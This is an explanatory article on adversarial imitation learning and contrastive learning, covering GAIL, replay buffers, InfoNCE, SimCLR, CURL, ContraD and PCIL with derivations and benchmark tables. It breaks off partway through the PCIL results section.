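# Contrastive learning on agent replay data in adversarial imitation learning

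## How adversarial imitation and contrastive learning work

Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to copy an expert without a predefined reward for the task. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase this reward.

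Demonstrations are usually scarce in this setting, while the agent's own experience accumulates throughout training. Standard AIL uses that experience in the discriminator only as examples of non-expert behavior. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups tried to learn more from it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar inputs similarly and dissimilar inputs differently. Their methods differ mostly in the details of a loss function, which make sense only to a reader who understands both AIL and contrastive learning.

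### The GAIL loop

The most direct way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) noted that it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because small errors carry the agent into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where the errors compound. Their alternative, GAIL, compares the agent's whole distribution of behaviour with the expert's. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trace the adversarial branch of imitation learning back to GAIL in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

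Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step on these agent samples and on samples from the demonstrations. Its output D(x), a number between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the state-action pair x came from the expert.
3. The algorithm converts D(x) into a reward, r(x) = −log(1 − D(x)).
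4. A reinforcement-learning step changes the policy so that it earns more of that reward.

The next round starts with a slightly better agent, so the discriminator has a slightly harder job. Formally, the two networks push one quantity in opposite directions:

V = average of log D(x) over expert samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over agent samples

Discriminator training raises V and policy training lowers it. Only the second term depends on the policy, and lowering log(1 − D) is the same as raising −log(1 − D), which is where the reward comes from. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, with D high for agent samples, so their policy minimises a cost of log D. They also allowed for a bonus for randomness in the policy, which they used on only one of their nine tasks.)

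Why should this produce imitation? Write q(x) for how often the expert produces the pair x, and p(x) for how often the agent does. For a fixed policy, the discriminator that maximises V is

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

Substituting this into V gives JS(p, q) − log 4. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon define as KL(p, m) + KL(q, m), where m is the even mixture of p and q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the first distribution to the second. JS is zero only when p and q are identical, so a policy that lowers V against an ideal discriminator brings its distribution of behaviour closer to the expert's. When the two distributions match, the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2 everywhere.

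Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the discriminator as an estimator of the ratio q/p. By the same algebra, the GAIL reward with an ideal discriminator equals log(1 + q/p). A pair that the expert never produces gets a reward of 0, one that both produce equally often gets 0.69, and one that the expert produces twice as often as the agent gets 1.10. The reward has no upper limit. It is 2.3 at D = 0.9 and 4.6 at D = 0.99, so a discriminator that separates the two sources too confidently makes the reward very uneven. Chirra and colleagues note that AIL has a reputation for instability and that most attempts to fix it have focused on the discriminator.

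The reward is also never negative, so an agent can gain by prolonging an episode, which affects how any benchmark score should be read. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert walks from a start to a middle state to a goal. An agent that steps back to the start once before finishing collects the reward for the first step twice. With an ideal discriminator and future rewards discounted by 1% per step, the agent gets 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the direct route. In other tasks the bias helps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5. The agent saw no expert data but still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning did. Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after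 the episode ends, so that this state no longer has a default value of zero.

### The replay buffer

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it can learn a reward from 200 expert transitions, taken from four trajectories, but may need 25 million environment steps before the policy converges. That many steps is infeasible for most physical robots. GAIL needs so many because its policy update is on-policy, meaning it uses only data from the current policy and discards each batch afterwards.

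Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. They store every transition (the state, the action and the state that followed) in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses an off-policy algorithm to train the policy on these batches, together with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action. The discriminator also takes its agent samples from the buffer. Each time the method samples a transition to train the policy and critic, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator, because the discriminator changes during training. Kostrikov and colleagues report that the method reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average.

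The drawback of training on replay data is that the discriminator no longer compares the expert with the current agent alone. A replay buffer mixes samples from every policy during training, from the initial random one to the latest. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the buffer as a whole. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights might make the updates noisy. They found that the algorithm worked well without them.

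This omission changes the discriminator's output even when the agent imitates the expert perfectly. Suppose half the buffer comes from early policies that never reached the expert's states, and half from a policy that now copies the expert perfectly. On the expert's states, an ideal discriminator outputs 2/3 instead of 1/2, the value that would mean it can't tell agent from expert. Half of its "not expert" examples are also mislabelled, because they are identical to expert behaviour.

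On standard benchmarks this seems to do little harm. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared design choices by training more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks. It found that off-policy learning was necessary for good sample efficiency. Results were best when the discriminator's agent samples came from the largest possible buffer, and in most environments that meant never deleting anything. But the agents received short lists of numbers as input, not images.

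The practice has since spread beyond robot control. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to language-model reasoning. It trains the discriminator on buffers of past traces to broaden its data and steady a target that otherwise shifts with every policy update. *TAD* (2026), which distills robot policies that take images and language as input, replays old data to the discriminator but trains the policy only on the current batch.

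### Why images are harder

In the usual benchmarks, a state is a list of joint positions and velocities. If a knee bends, one number changes, and the discriminator can respond to it directly. A camera image of the same robot consists of thousands of numbers, and nearly all of them stay the same when the knee bends. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows two images that look almost alike even though their underlying positions and velocities differ greatly.

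Visual AIL therefore puts an encoder in front of the discriminator. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and a small network on top turns the vector into D. Video demonstrations often lack the expert's actions, in which case D depends on images alone. The method depends on the encoder giving different vectors to images that look alike but mean different things. The encoder gets little training signal for this, because each image has only one label, expert or agent, and the images in the agent class keep changing as the policy improves.

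An encoder can also satisfy that signal by learning the wrong features. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) found that discriminators tend to rely on visual features that correlate with the expert label but have nothing to do with the task. For example, if the lighting differed slightly on the day of the demonstrations, brightness alone would separate expert data from agent data, and the discriminator would be highly accurate but produce a useless reward.

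### InfoNCE

Contrastive learning gives the encoder a second training signal that doesn't require labels for how good a state is. The encoder learns to represent a sample, called the anchor, similarly to a positive sample and differently from negative samples. Without negatives, the encoder could match every positive perfectly by mapping all inputs to the same vector, a failure that *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) calls representation collapse.

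The most common loss is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats the problem as a multiple-choice test in which the encoder has to pick the positive out of a line-up. With s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to its positive and s⁻ for its similarity to each negative, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

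The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to the right answer. Most methods discussed here measure similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction and ignores length. The constant τ is the temperature, which sets how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability.

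Take an anchor with similarity 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 and 0.0 to two negatives.

| Temperature | exp(0.9/τ) | exp(0.1/τ) | exp(0.0/τ) | Probability of the positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 8,103 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.0005 |

An encoder that gave all three candidates the same similarity would score log 3, or 1.10, at either temperature. At temperature 0.5, pushing the negatives further away would still reduce the example's loss by a fair amount, while at temperature 0.1 the loss is already close to zero. If the first negative's similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.8, nearly matching the positive's, the loss roughly doubles to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 but jumps from 0.0005 to 0.31 at temperature 0.1. A low temperature thus concentrates training on hard negatives, which the encoder nearly confuses with the positive. Whether that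 is desirable depends on whether they really are negatives, which is far from certain in a buffer of agent states of mixed quality.

InfoNCE and the GAIL discriminator both estimate density ratios. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible InfoNCE score is proportional to how much more likely a sample is given the anchor than it is in general. The discriminator estimates the ratio between expert and agent densities, and it rates one sample at a time, whereas InfoNCE rates pairs of anchor and sample.

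### Views and projection heads

The formula doesn't specify where positives come from. Van den Oord and colleagues used future observations from the same sequence. Later imitation methods borrowed the SimCLR recipe, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) developed for photographs in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch of N. The two views of one image are each other's positives, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. A batch of 4,096 images therefore supplies 8,190 negatives per pair without extra labelling.

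The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues suspected that with random cropping alone, the network could match two views by their colour histograms and learn little else, so they distorted the colours as well. The choice needs more care for a robot, because training on rotated views would teach an encoder to ignore orientation, which may be what distinguishes a standing body from a falling one.

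SimCLR has a partial safeguard against this. It computes the loss on the output of a projection head, a small extra network on top of the encoder, and discards the head after training. In one test, Chen and colleagues added rotation to the alterations and then trained a classifier to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the head's, where guessing gives 25%, so most of the information about rotation was lost in the head. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, classification was also more than ten percentage points more accurate with the encoder's output than with the head's.

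Chen and colleagues' results are also a reason not to read too much into a low contrastive loss. At temperature 0.05, the network picked the right positive 90.5% of the time, and a simple classifier on top of its features reached 59.7% accuracy on ImageNet. At 0.1, it picked the right positive slightly less often, 87.8% of the time, but the classifier reached 64.4%. Matching accuracy is related to how useful the features are for another task, but it is an imperfect guide. In imitation learning, that other task is producing a reward that an agent can learn from.

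### CURL, the precedent in ordinary reinforcement learning

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, brought this recipe to agents that learn from pixels with a known reward. Their argument was that if the physical state is present in the image, an agent with the right encoder should learn from images about as fast as from the state itself. CURL draws a batch from the replay buffer and makes two views of each observation, which is a short stack of consecutive frames. One encoder processes the first view. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, processes the other. An InfoNCE loss pulls matching views together, with the rest of the batch as negatives, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on the same batch. The first encoder receives gradients from the contrastive loss and from the critic. (For similarity CURL uses a learned bilinear product,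 which worked better in its tests than the cosine.)

After 100,000 environment steps on 16 simulated control tasks, CURL's median performance was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading earlier method. On 26 Atari games, its median was 1.2 times that of earlier methods. CURL also matched an agent that received the physical state directly on most of the control tasks. Among later extensions, *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) adds a Transformer that processes consecutive frames as a sequence.

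CURL's results are limited evidence for how contrastive learning would work in imitation, for two reasons. First, altering the images may account for part of the gain. Wang and colleagues point to RAD, another 2020 method, which trains the reinforcement learner directly on altered images without a contrastive loss and also learns efficiently. Second, CURL's reward comes from the environment, so changes to the encoder don't affect it. In AIL, the discriminator may use the same encoder, so a contrastive loss can change the reward.

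### Which samples are similar?

CURL and SimCLR treat only two views of the same image as similar. A supervised contrastive loss, which Wang and colleagues credit to Khosla and colleagues (2020), uses class labels to decide which samples are similar. It treats every sample of the anchor's class as a positive and averages the InfoNCE term over all of them. In *Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning*, Celemin, Brennan and colleagues (2025) use such a loss, without a discriminator, to train an encoder to pick out the parts of a game screen that are relevant to the player's next action.

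The choice of positives can reverse the direction in which training moves a sample. In the earlier example, the anchor's similarities to the three samples are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, the temperature is 0.5, and the loss is 0.31. If the sample at 0.1 belongs to the anchor's class, it also counts as a positive. Its term in the average is 1.91, which raises the loss to 1.11, no better than if the encoder could not tell the three samples apart. The vectors are the same, but training now pulls that sample toward the anchor instead of pushing it away.

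Contrastive learning requires a choice about which samples count as similar, and the loss function alone does not determine that choice. For photographs of cats and dogs, someone can define the classes in advance. A replay buffer records only that the agent produced each state, and the agent's later states may resemble the expert's more than they resemble its own early failures. PCIL (2023) nonetheless treats all agent samples as negatives for the expert's, whereas Wang and colleagues' CAIL (2024) treats each agent state as partly expert.

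## Two studies from 2021 that pointed in opposite directions

Two studies from 2021 offer evidence on whether contrastive learning helps a discriminator. One applied it to image generation and reported large gains, while the other used it to pretrain encoders for GAIL and found almost no benefit. The studies applied the contrastive loss at different times and to different data, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

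### ContraD: a contrastive discriminator for images

GAIL's adversarial game comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random vectors into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. GAIL's policy corresponds to the generator, and the expert's data corresponds to the real images.

A GAN discriminator tends to overfit when there are few training images. Augmentation, which randomly alters the images the discriminator receives, reduces the problem. But Jeong and Shin (2021), in *Training GANs with Stronger Augmentations via Contrastive Discriminator*, noted that earlier work had found only mild alterations useful, such as flips and small shifts. They wanted a discriminator that could also train on SimCLR's much stronger augmentations, which crop, recolour and blur each image.

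Their method, ContraD, trains the encoder with two contrastive losses:

- **Real images** get the SimCLR loss, with only other real images as negatives.
- **Generated images** get a supervised contrastive loss. All generated images in the batch are positives for one another, and all views of real images are negatives.

In a batch of 256 real and 256 generated images, a real view therefore has one positive and 510 negatives, while a generated view has 255 positives and 512 negatives.

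The discriminator's usual real-or-generated classification loss trains only a two-layer head on top of the encoder, because the method blocks the gradient at the head's input. The encoder learns to separate real from generated images only through the second contrastive loss. Jeong and Shin found that replacing this loss with the ordinary GAN loss could completely cancel the method's benefit.

The two contrastive losses also conflict, because the loss on generated images encourages the encoder to map all real images to a single point, while the SimCLR loss pushes them apart. ContraD therefore computes each loss on its own projection head. With a shared head, Jeong and Shin could not get reasonable results from a larger discriminator.

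### Where ContraD's gains came from

The main measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier. A lower FID is better. The middle column below gives the best competing augmentation method in each setting.

| Dataset and networks | Plain GAN | Best augmentation method | ContraD |
|---|---|---|---|
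| CIFAR-10, small discriminator | 26.6 | 14.0 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger discriminator | 41.3 | 22.8 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR-10, StyleGAN2 | 11.1 | 9.89 | 9.80 |
| CIFAR-100, StyleGAN2 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, small discriminator | 24.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

The gains are large with simple networks and slight with StyleGAN2, the strongest architecture in the table. On animal faces, ContraD beat a newer augmentation method for dogs and wild animals but lost for cats, 3.82 to 3.55. ContraD generally trained on batches two to eight times larger than its competitors, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. The difference in batch size probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where ContraD still reached 11.1 with the small discriminator at a batch size of 256.

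When Jeong and Shin restricted ContraD to flips and shifts, its FID on CIFAR-10 worsened from 10.9 to 13.7, barely better than the 14.0 of the best competitor with the same augmentations. When they gave that competitor SimCLR's augmentations, its FID worsened to 20.6. So most of ContraD's advantage in this setting seems to come from its ability to tolerate strong augmentations, and much less from the contrastive loss itself.

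The other test removed one component at a time. The result without the loss on generated images is expected, since nothing then trains the encoder to separate the two sources.

| Version of ContraD (CIFAR-10 FID) | Small discriminator | Larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Discriminator loss also trains the encoder | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| No SimCLR loss on real images | 11.9 | 182 |
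| No contrastive loss on generated images | 210 | 232 |

The SimCLR loss and the blocked gradient were both essential for the larger discriminator, but each made a difference of less than one point for the small one.

Generated images also improved the encoder's features. Jeong and Shin trained a simple classifier on the frozen encoder and another on an encoder trained with the SimCLR loss alone. With the larger discriminator, accuracy rose from 80.3% with SimCLR alone to 85.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 41.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-100. This is the study's most encouraging result for imitation learning, because it suggests that an encoder can learn something useful about the target data from samples that come from another source.

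### How far the image results carry over

ContraD applies its SimCLR loss to real images, and CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 of them for training. In imitation learning, demonstrations take the place of real images, and they are scarce. Wang and colleagues later applied a SimCLR-style loss to the agent's states instead, in CAIL. Jeong and Shin had considered adding such a loss on generated images to ContraD, but preferred their simpler design for its performance and because it needed less computation.

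A later GAN study offers some support for the reversal. In *FakeCLR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained GANs on small sets of face photographs and added a contrastive loss to either the real or the generated images. With 100 photographs, the baseline had an FID of 82. The loss on real images worsened it to 107, and the loss on generated images improved it to 76.6. With 5,000 photographs, both helped, improving the FID from 9.39 to 8.50 with the loss on real images and 8.31 with the loss on generated ones. So when real data are scarce, a contrastive loss seems safer on the generated samples, which are plentiful, though the gain was small.

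Li, Wang and colleagues achieved a much larger gain, to an FID of 43.35 with 100 photographs, by choosing the positive differently. They slightly changed the random vector used to generate an image and took the resulting image as the positive. A replay buffer has no direct equivalent, since an agent can't regenerate a stored state from a slightly different random input.

The settings differ in two other ways. ContraD's generated images always come from the current generator, whereas a replay buffer mixes data from many past policies. A generator also learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output, which indicates how to change each pixel, while a GAIL policy receives only a reward for each step, so a discriminator that works well for training a generator may not work well for training a policy.

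### Pretraining an encoder for GAIL

Chen, Toyer and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, tested imitation directly. They presented the study at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. (This is a different Chen from the author of SimCLR.) Their ten tasks came from three suites:

- three simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite;
- four video games from Procgen, whose levels vary at random;
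- three tasks from MAGICAL, which tests whether an agent can cope with changes in colours, shapes and dynamics.

Most of the experiments used behavioural cloning, but one set used GAIL. Chen and colleagues first trained an encoder on images without any imitation loss, then used its weights to initialize both the GAIL policy and the discriminator. They tried five pretraining methods, two of them contrastive: SimCLR and a temporal version of contrastive predictive coding, in which the positive is a frame from eight steps away.

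The control runs used the same GAIL settings but started from random weights. Both the pretrained and control runs augmented only the discriminator's inputs, because GAIL did not train reliably when the policy's inputs were augmented too. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding pretraining to augmentation.

The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over at least five random seeds. The Procgen scores are from the levels used in training. Scores run from 0 to 1,000 in the control suite and from 0 to 1 in MAGICAL. Behavioural cloning with augmentation is included to show what was achievable on each task.

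| Task | Cloning, augmented | GAIL, no augmentation | GAIL, augmented | Augmented + SimCLR | Augmented + temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 690 | 75 ± 40 | 449 ± 67 | 265 ± 58 | 360 ± 74 |
| finger-spin | 730 | 0 ± 0 | 868 ± 12 | 800 ± 23 | 748 ± 72 |
| reacher-easy | 874 | 89 ± 88 | 221 ± 162 | 21 ± 23 | 118 ± 88 |
| CoinRun | 8.1 | 2.80 ± 0.89 | 3.31 ± 0.44 | 2.15 ± 1.53 | 3.28 ± 2.62 |
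| Fruitbot | 18.3 | −2.63 ± 0.30 | −2.42 ± 0.42 | −2.47 ± 0.15 | −2.38 ± 0.31 |
| Jumper | 8.1 | 3.47 ± 0.53 | 3.44 ± 0.52 | 3.36 ± 0.53 | 2.69 ± 1.31 |
| Miner | 9.8 | 0.77 ± 0.18 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.14 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| MatchRegions | 0.43 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.12 |
| MoveToCorner | 0.78 | 0.55 ± 0.14 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.15 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.74 | 0.60 ± 0.14 | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

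SimCLR pretraining had a higher mean than augmentation alone on two of the ten tasks, by margins well within the noise. Temporal pretraining had a higher mean on four. The only statistically significant gain was from temporal pretraining on Miner, where GAIL scored below 1 and behavioral cloning scored 9.8. Augmentation raised the score on finger-spin from 0 to 868.

On the control suite, contrastive pretraining looks harmful. SimCLR cut the cheetah-run score by 41%, from 449 to 265. Chen and colleagues tested only for significant improvements, so their table does not flag this drop. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Across all five pretraining methods and both training and test levels, eight of 70 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the eight were on CoinRun, where two non-contrastive methods raised the score from about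 3.3 to about 6. One predicts the next frame from the current frame and action, and the other predicts which action connects two frames.

The Procgen results provide little evidence for or against contrastive learning. On Fruitbot, the expert averaged 29.75 and every version of GAIL scored below zero. On CoinRun and Jumper, the expert averaged 8.7 and augmented GAIL reached less than half of that. If GAIL fails on a task whatever its starting weights, we can't use that task to compare the weights. GAIL may have done poorly partly because each agent had only 500,000 environment steps, a small fraction of what GAIL can need even on tasks without images.

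### What the negative result covers

The study contains much less unlabelled agent data than its size suggests. Only the MAGICAL tasks added any, with pretraining that used 150,000 steps of random actions as well as the demonstrations. In the other two suites, the encoder trained on the same demonstrations that GAIL later used, so pretraining added no new images. Those demonstrations were also plentiful, with 250 expert trajectories for each control task and about 110,000 frames for each game.

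MAGICAL is thus the only suite that tests whether extra agent data helps, and the effect of SimCLR there was between −0.01 and +0.03. Even this is a weak test of learning from replay data, because random behaviour resembles the oldest part of a replay buffer and includes few of the later, more expert-like states.

The studies also differ in when they applied the contrastive loss. Chen and colleagues tested GAIL only with contrastive pretraining, which ended before adversarial training began, so the discriminator's loss could then overwrite what the encoder had learned. ContraD's results suggest that this could matter, since letting the discriminator's loss update its larger encoder raised the FID from 10.6 to 28.0 even with the contrastive losses still active. Neither study tested whether overwriting explains the GAIL results.

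Chen and colleagues ran a contrastive loss alongside behavioural cloning, with mixed results. SimCLR raised the cheetah-run score from 690 to 717 but lowered the score on Fruitbot's training levels from 18.3 to 13.4. The temporal loss lowered the MatchRegions score from 0.43 to 0.01.

Chen and colleagues found that pretraining an encoder, mostly on demonstrations, does not reliably improve GAIL when the discriminator already uses augmentation. They did not test a contrastive loss that runs during adversarial training, or one that uses a replay buffer, which their on-policy version of GAIL did not have. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning*, read the study more broadly, as showing that contrastive learning does not greatly improve AIL. Chen and colleagues were more cautious, and warned in their statement of limitations that the findings may not extend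 to methods that also learn a reward. It also says that they investigated policy learning only with behavioural cloning, which overlooks their own GAIL experiments.

### Why pretraining may have helped so little

Chen and colleagues offered several tentative explanations, one of which concerns the images. In a standard classification dataset, a plane against the sky looks nothing like a deer in a forest, so an encoder that captures the most obvious visual differences already captures much of what a classifier needs. In a control task, a barely visible change of a few degrees in the agent's heading can determine whether it should turn left or right.

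A related explanation is that each pretraining method rests on implicit assumptions about which features matter. Chen and colleagues examined encoders pretrained with SimCLR using saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influences a network's output. On finger-spin, where the background hardly changes, the moving objects had the most influence. On CoinRun, the influence came mainly from the background, whose outline shifts quickly as the player moves, which makes frames easy to tell apart. Obstacles and gold matter more for playing the game but are less useful for matching views. More data would not fix this, because the encoder is already solving the contrastive task.

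Chen and colleagues also considered whether pretraining suits some prediction targets better than others. They plotted vectors for seven expert CoinRun demonstrations, using an encoder trained by image reconstruction rather than contrastive learning. The vectors grouped by expected future reward, not by the expert's action. Such features might help a network that predicts reward more than one that picks actions. If so, pretraining should have helped the GAIL discriminator, which is close to a reward function, but it did not. This made them cautious about the idea, though they pointed out that a GAIL discriminator doesn't generally converge to a valid reward for the task.

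Later work in ordinary reinforcement learning makes it harder to attribute the negative result to pretraining alone. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) extended the CURL design, in which the extra loss trains the encoder throughout reinforcement learning. They tested many such losses, contrastive and otherwise, and ran an evolutionary search for the best combination. Given the same data and augmentation, no single loss or combination meaningfully outperformed well-designed augmentation alone. As with CURL, however, the reward came from the environment, not a discriminator.

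## PCIL: agent data used only as negatives

Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning (PCIL) (Huang et al., ICML 2023) uses a contrastive loss to train the network that produces the reward. Chen and colleagues had found little benefit from contrastive pretraining in GAIL, which Huang and colleagues attributed to the usual choice of positives, altered copies of the same sample. PCIL instead uses a different expert sample as the positive for each expert sample, and uses agent samples only as negatives.

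### What a binary classifier leaves open

A discriminator only has to put expert and agent samples on opposite sides of a boundary. Suppose its encoder maps two expert samples to (1, 5) and (1, −5), and an agent sample to (−1, 5). The sign of the first coordinate classifies all three correctly, but the expert samples are 10 units apart and the agent sample is only 2 units from one of them. Huang and colleagues argue that such an encoder may miss what expert transitions have in common and rely on fragile features that happen to separate expert from agent samples, which could make the reward poor.

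The example suggests a fault but doesn't prove it. A GAIL reward depends only on D, and D ignores the second coordinate in the example, so the distance between the two expert samples does no harm by itself. Experiments would have to show whether grouping expert samples more tightly gives a better reward.

### The argument against views as positives

SimCLR-style losses define similarity through augmentation, which Huang and colleagues consider too weak for imitation. They describe a robot that has to act at an exact point and narrowly misses it. Just before that moment, the states that lead to success and to failure look almost the same and may differ only in one distance. Two augmented views of the same state usually differ far more, so an encoder that learns to ignore the differences between views may also ignore the difference between success and failure.

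This problem is more serious for some alterations than for others. Shifting a whole image by a few pixels doesn't change the distance between a gripper and an object, so an encoder can ignore the shift and still represent the distance, but a crop that cuts off the object removes that information. Huang and colleagues did not test the argument directly, because their experiments used physical states instead of images and included no encoder trained on altered copies.

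### The loss and the reward

PCIL's encoder maps each transition to a vector of 64 numbers with length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 128 transitions from the demonstrations and 128 from the replay buffer.
2. Each expert transition serves as an anchor. Any other expert transition can be its positive, and all 128 agent transitions are its negatives.
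3. The encoder takes a gradient step on the InfoNCE loss, with a temperature of 0.07.
4. The policy and critic train on a reward equal to the cosine similarity between the agent's transition and a randomly chosen expert transition.

(The general formula for the loss in Huang and colleagues' paper has a plus sign where a minus belongs. Minimising it as printed would push expert samples apart. The version with one negative, later in the paper, has the right sign.)

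With one positive and 128 negatives, an encoder that gives every candidate the same similarity to the anchor has a loss of log 129, or 4.86. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and every negative has 0.1, the loss is about 0.001. Raising one negative's similarity to 0.8 increases the loss to 0.22. At this low temperature, a single agent transition that resembles the expert's can supply nearly all of the training signal.

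PCIL's loss resembles the supervised contrastive loss, except that it does not pull agent samples toward one another, because the agent's transitions come from many different policies over the course of training.

In its exact form, the reward compares a transition with the average of all expert vectors:

r(x) = Φ(x) · (average of Φ over expert samples)

Here Φ is the encoder. Recomputing the average after every update would be slow, so Huang and colleagues use one random expert sample instead, and report that the average performs about as well. The reward always lies between −1 and 1, whereas GAIL's has no upper limit. Huang and colleagues also describe PCIL's reward as relatively smooth in practice. The contrastive loss may not be the only reason, because PCIL also adds a gradient penalty, which directly discourages the reward from changing sharply when the input changes slightly.

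PCIL's encoder, policy and critic share their first layers, but only the critic's gradient trains those layers. Unlike CURL's contrastive loss, PCIL's therefore influences the policy through the reward and does not shape the features the policy uses.

### The link to distribution matching

GAIL has a theoretical justification, because lowering V against an ideal discriminator brings the agent's distribution closer to the expert's. Huang and colleagues look for a similar result by connecting PCIL to apprenticeship learning, an approach from 2004. Apprenticeship learning chooses a reward function that maximises the gap between the expert's average reward and the agent's, and trains the policy to close that gap.

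The derivation considers a single negative. Writing s⁺ and s⁻ for the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative, and leaving out the temperature, the loss becomes

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

To first order, a Taylor expansion reduces this to s⁻ − s⁺, after dropping constants. Because the anchor, positive and negative are drawn independently, we can average over the anchor, which turns each similarity into the reward r defined above. The loss is then the agent's average reward minus the expert's, so minimising it maximises the expert's average reward relative to the agent's, as apprenticeship learning requires.

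Huang and colleagues then use the total variation distance, TV, to bound G, the largest gap any encoder can achieve. TV is half the total absolute difference between the expert's and agent's distributions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions match, to 1, when they do not overlap.

0.25 × TV ≤ G ≤ 2 × TV

The lower bound comes from constructing a reward that is high wherever the expert visits more often than the agent and lower elsewhere. The upper bound holds because the reward stays between −1 and 1. If TV is 0.4, for example, G lies between 0.1 and 0.8. These bounds are loose, but they guarantee that the gap is zero only when the two distributions match.

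The argument is weakest where it replaces the actual loss with a straight line, which is accurate only when s⁺ and s⁻ are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues take the expansion from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), where the derivation assumes that the positive is much closer to the anchor than the negative is. PCIL's temperature makes the mismatch worse, because it multiplies every difference in similarity by about 14. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the actual loss is about 0.00001 and hardly changes if the encoder separates the samples further. The straight line has a value of about −5, although the actual loss is never negative, and it keeps falling at a constant rate as the samples separate.

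The theorem also assumes an encoder flexible enough to express any reward it needs, and enough demonstrations to represent the expert's whole distribution. Its agent samples come from the current policy, while PCIL draws them from a replay buffer. In the earlier example of a perfect imitator whose buffer is half filled with early failures, the distance between the expert and the buffer is still 0.5. The bounds then put G between 0.125 and 1, even though the current policy already matches the expert. The theorem makes PCIL's objective reasonable, but does not guarantee that the algorithm as implemented will match the expert.

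### Results on physical states

Huang and colleagues tested PCIL on ten simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent received the physical state as a list of numbers, ranging from 2 for a pendulum to 56 for a four-legged robot. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the maximum score is 1,000. For each task, the researchers trained three experts on the true reward with DrQ-v2, a standard off-policy algorithm, and collected ten demonstrations from the best one.

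The PCIL paper compares its method with behavioural cloning, Discriminator-Actor-Critic and two methods that match the agent's trajectories to the expert's using optimal-transport distances. The reinforcement-learning methods all used DrQ-v2 to train the policy, for 2 million environment steps each. The results are averages over three random seeds.

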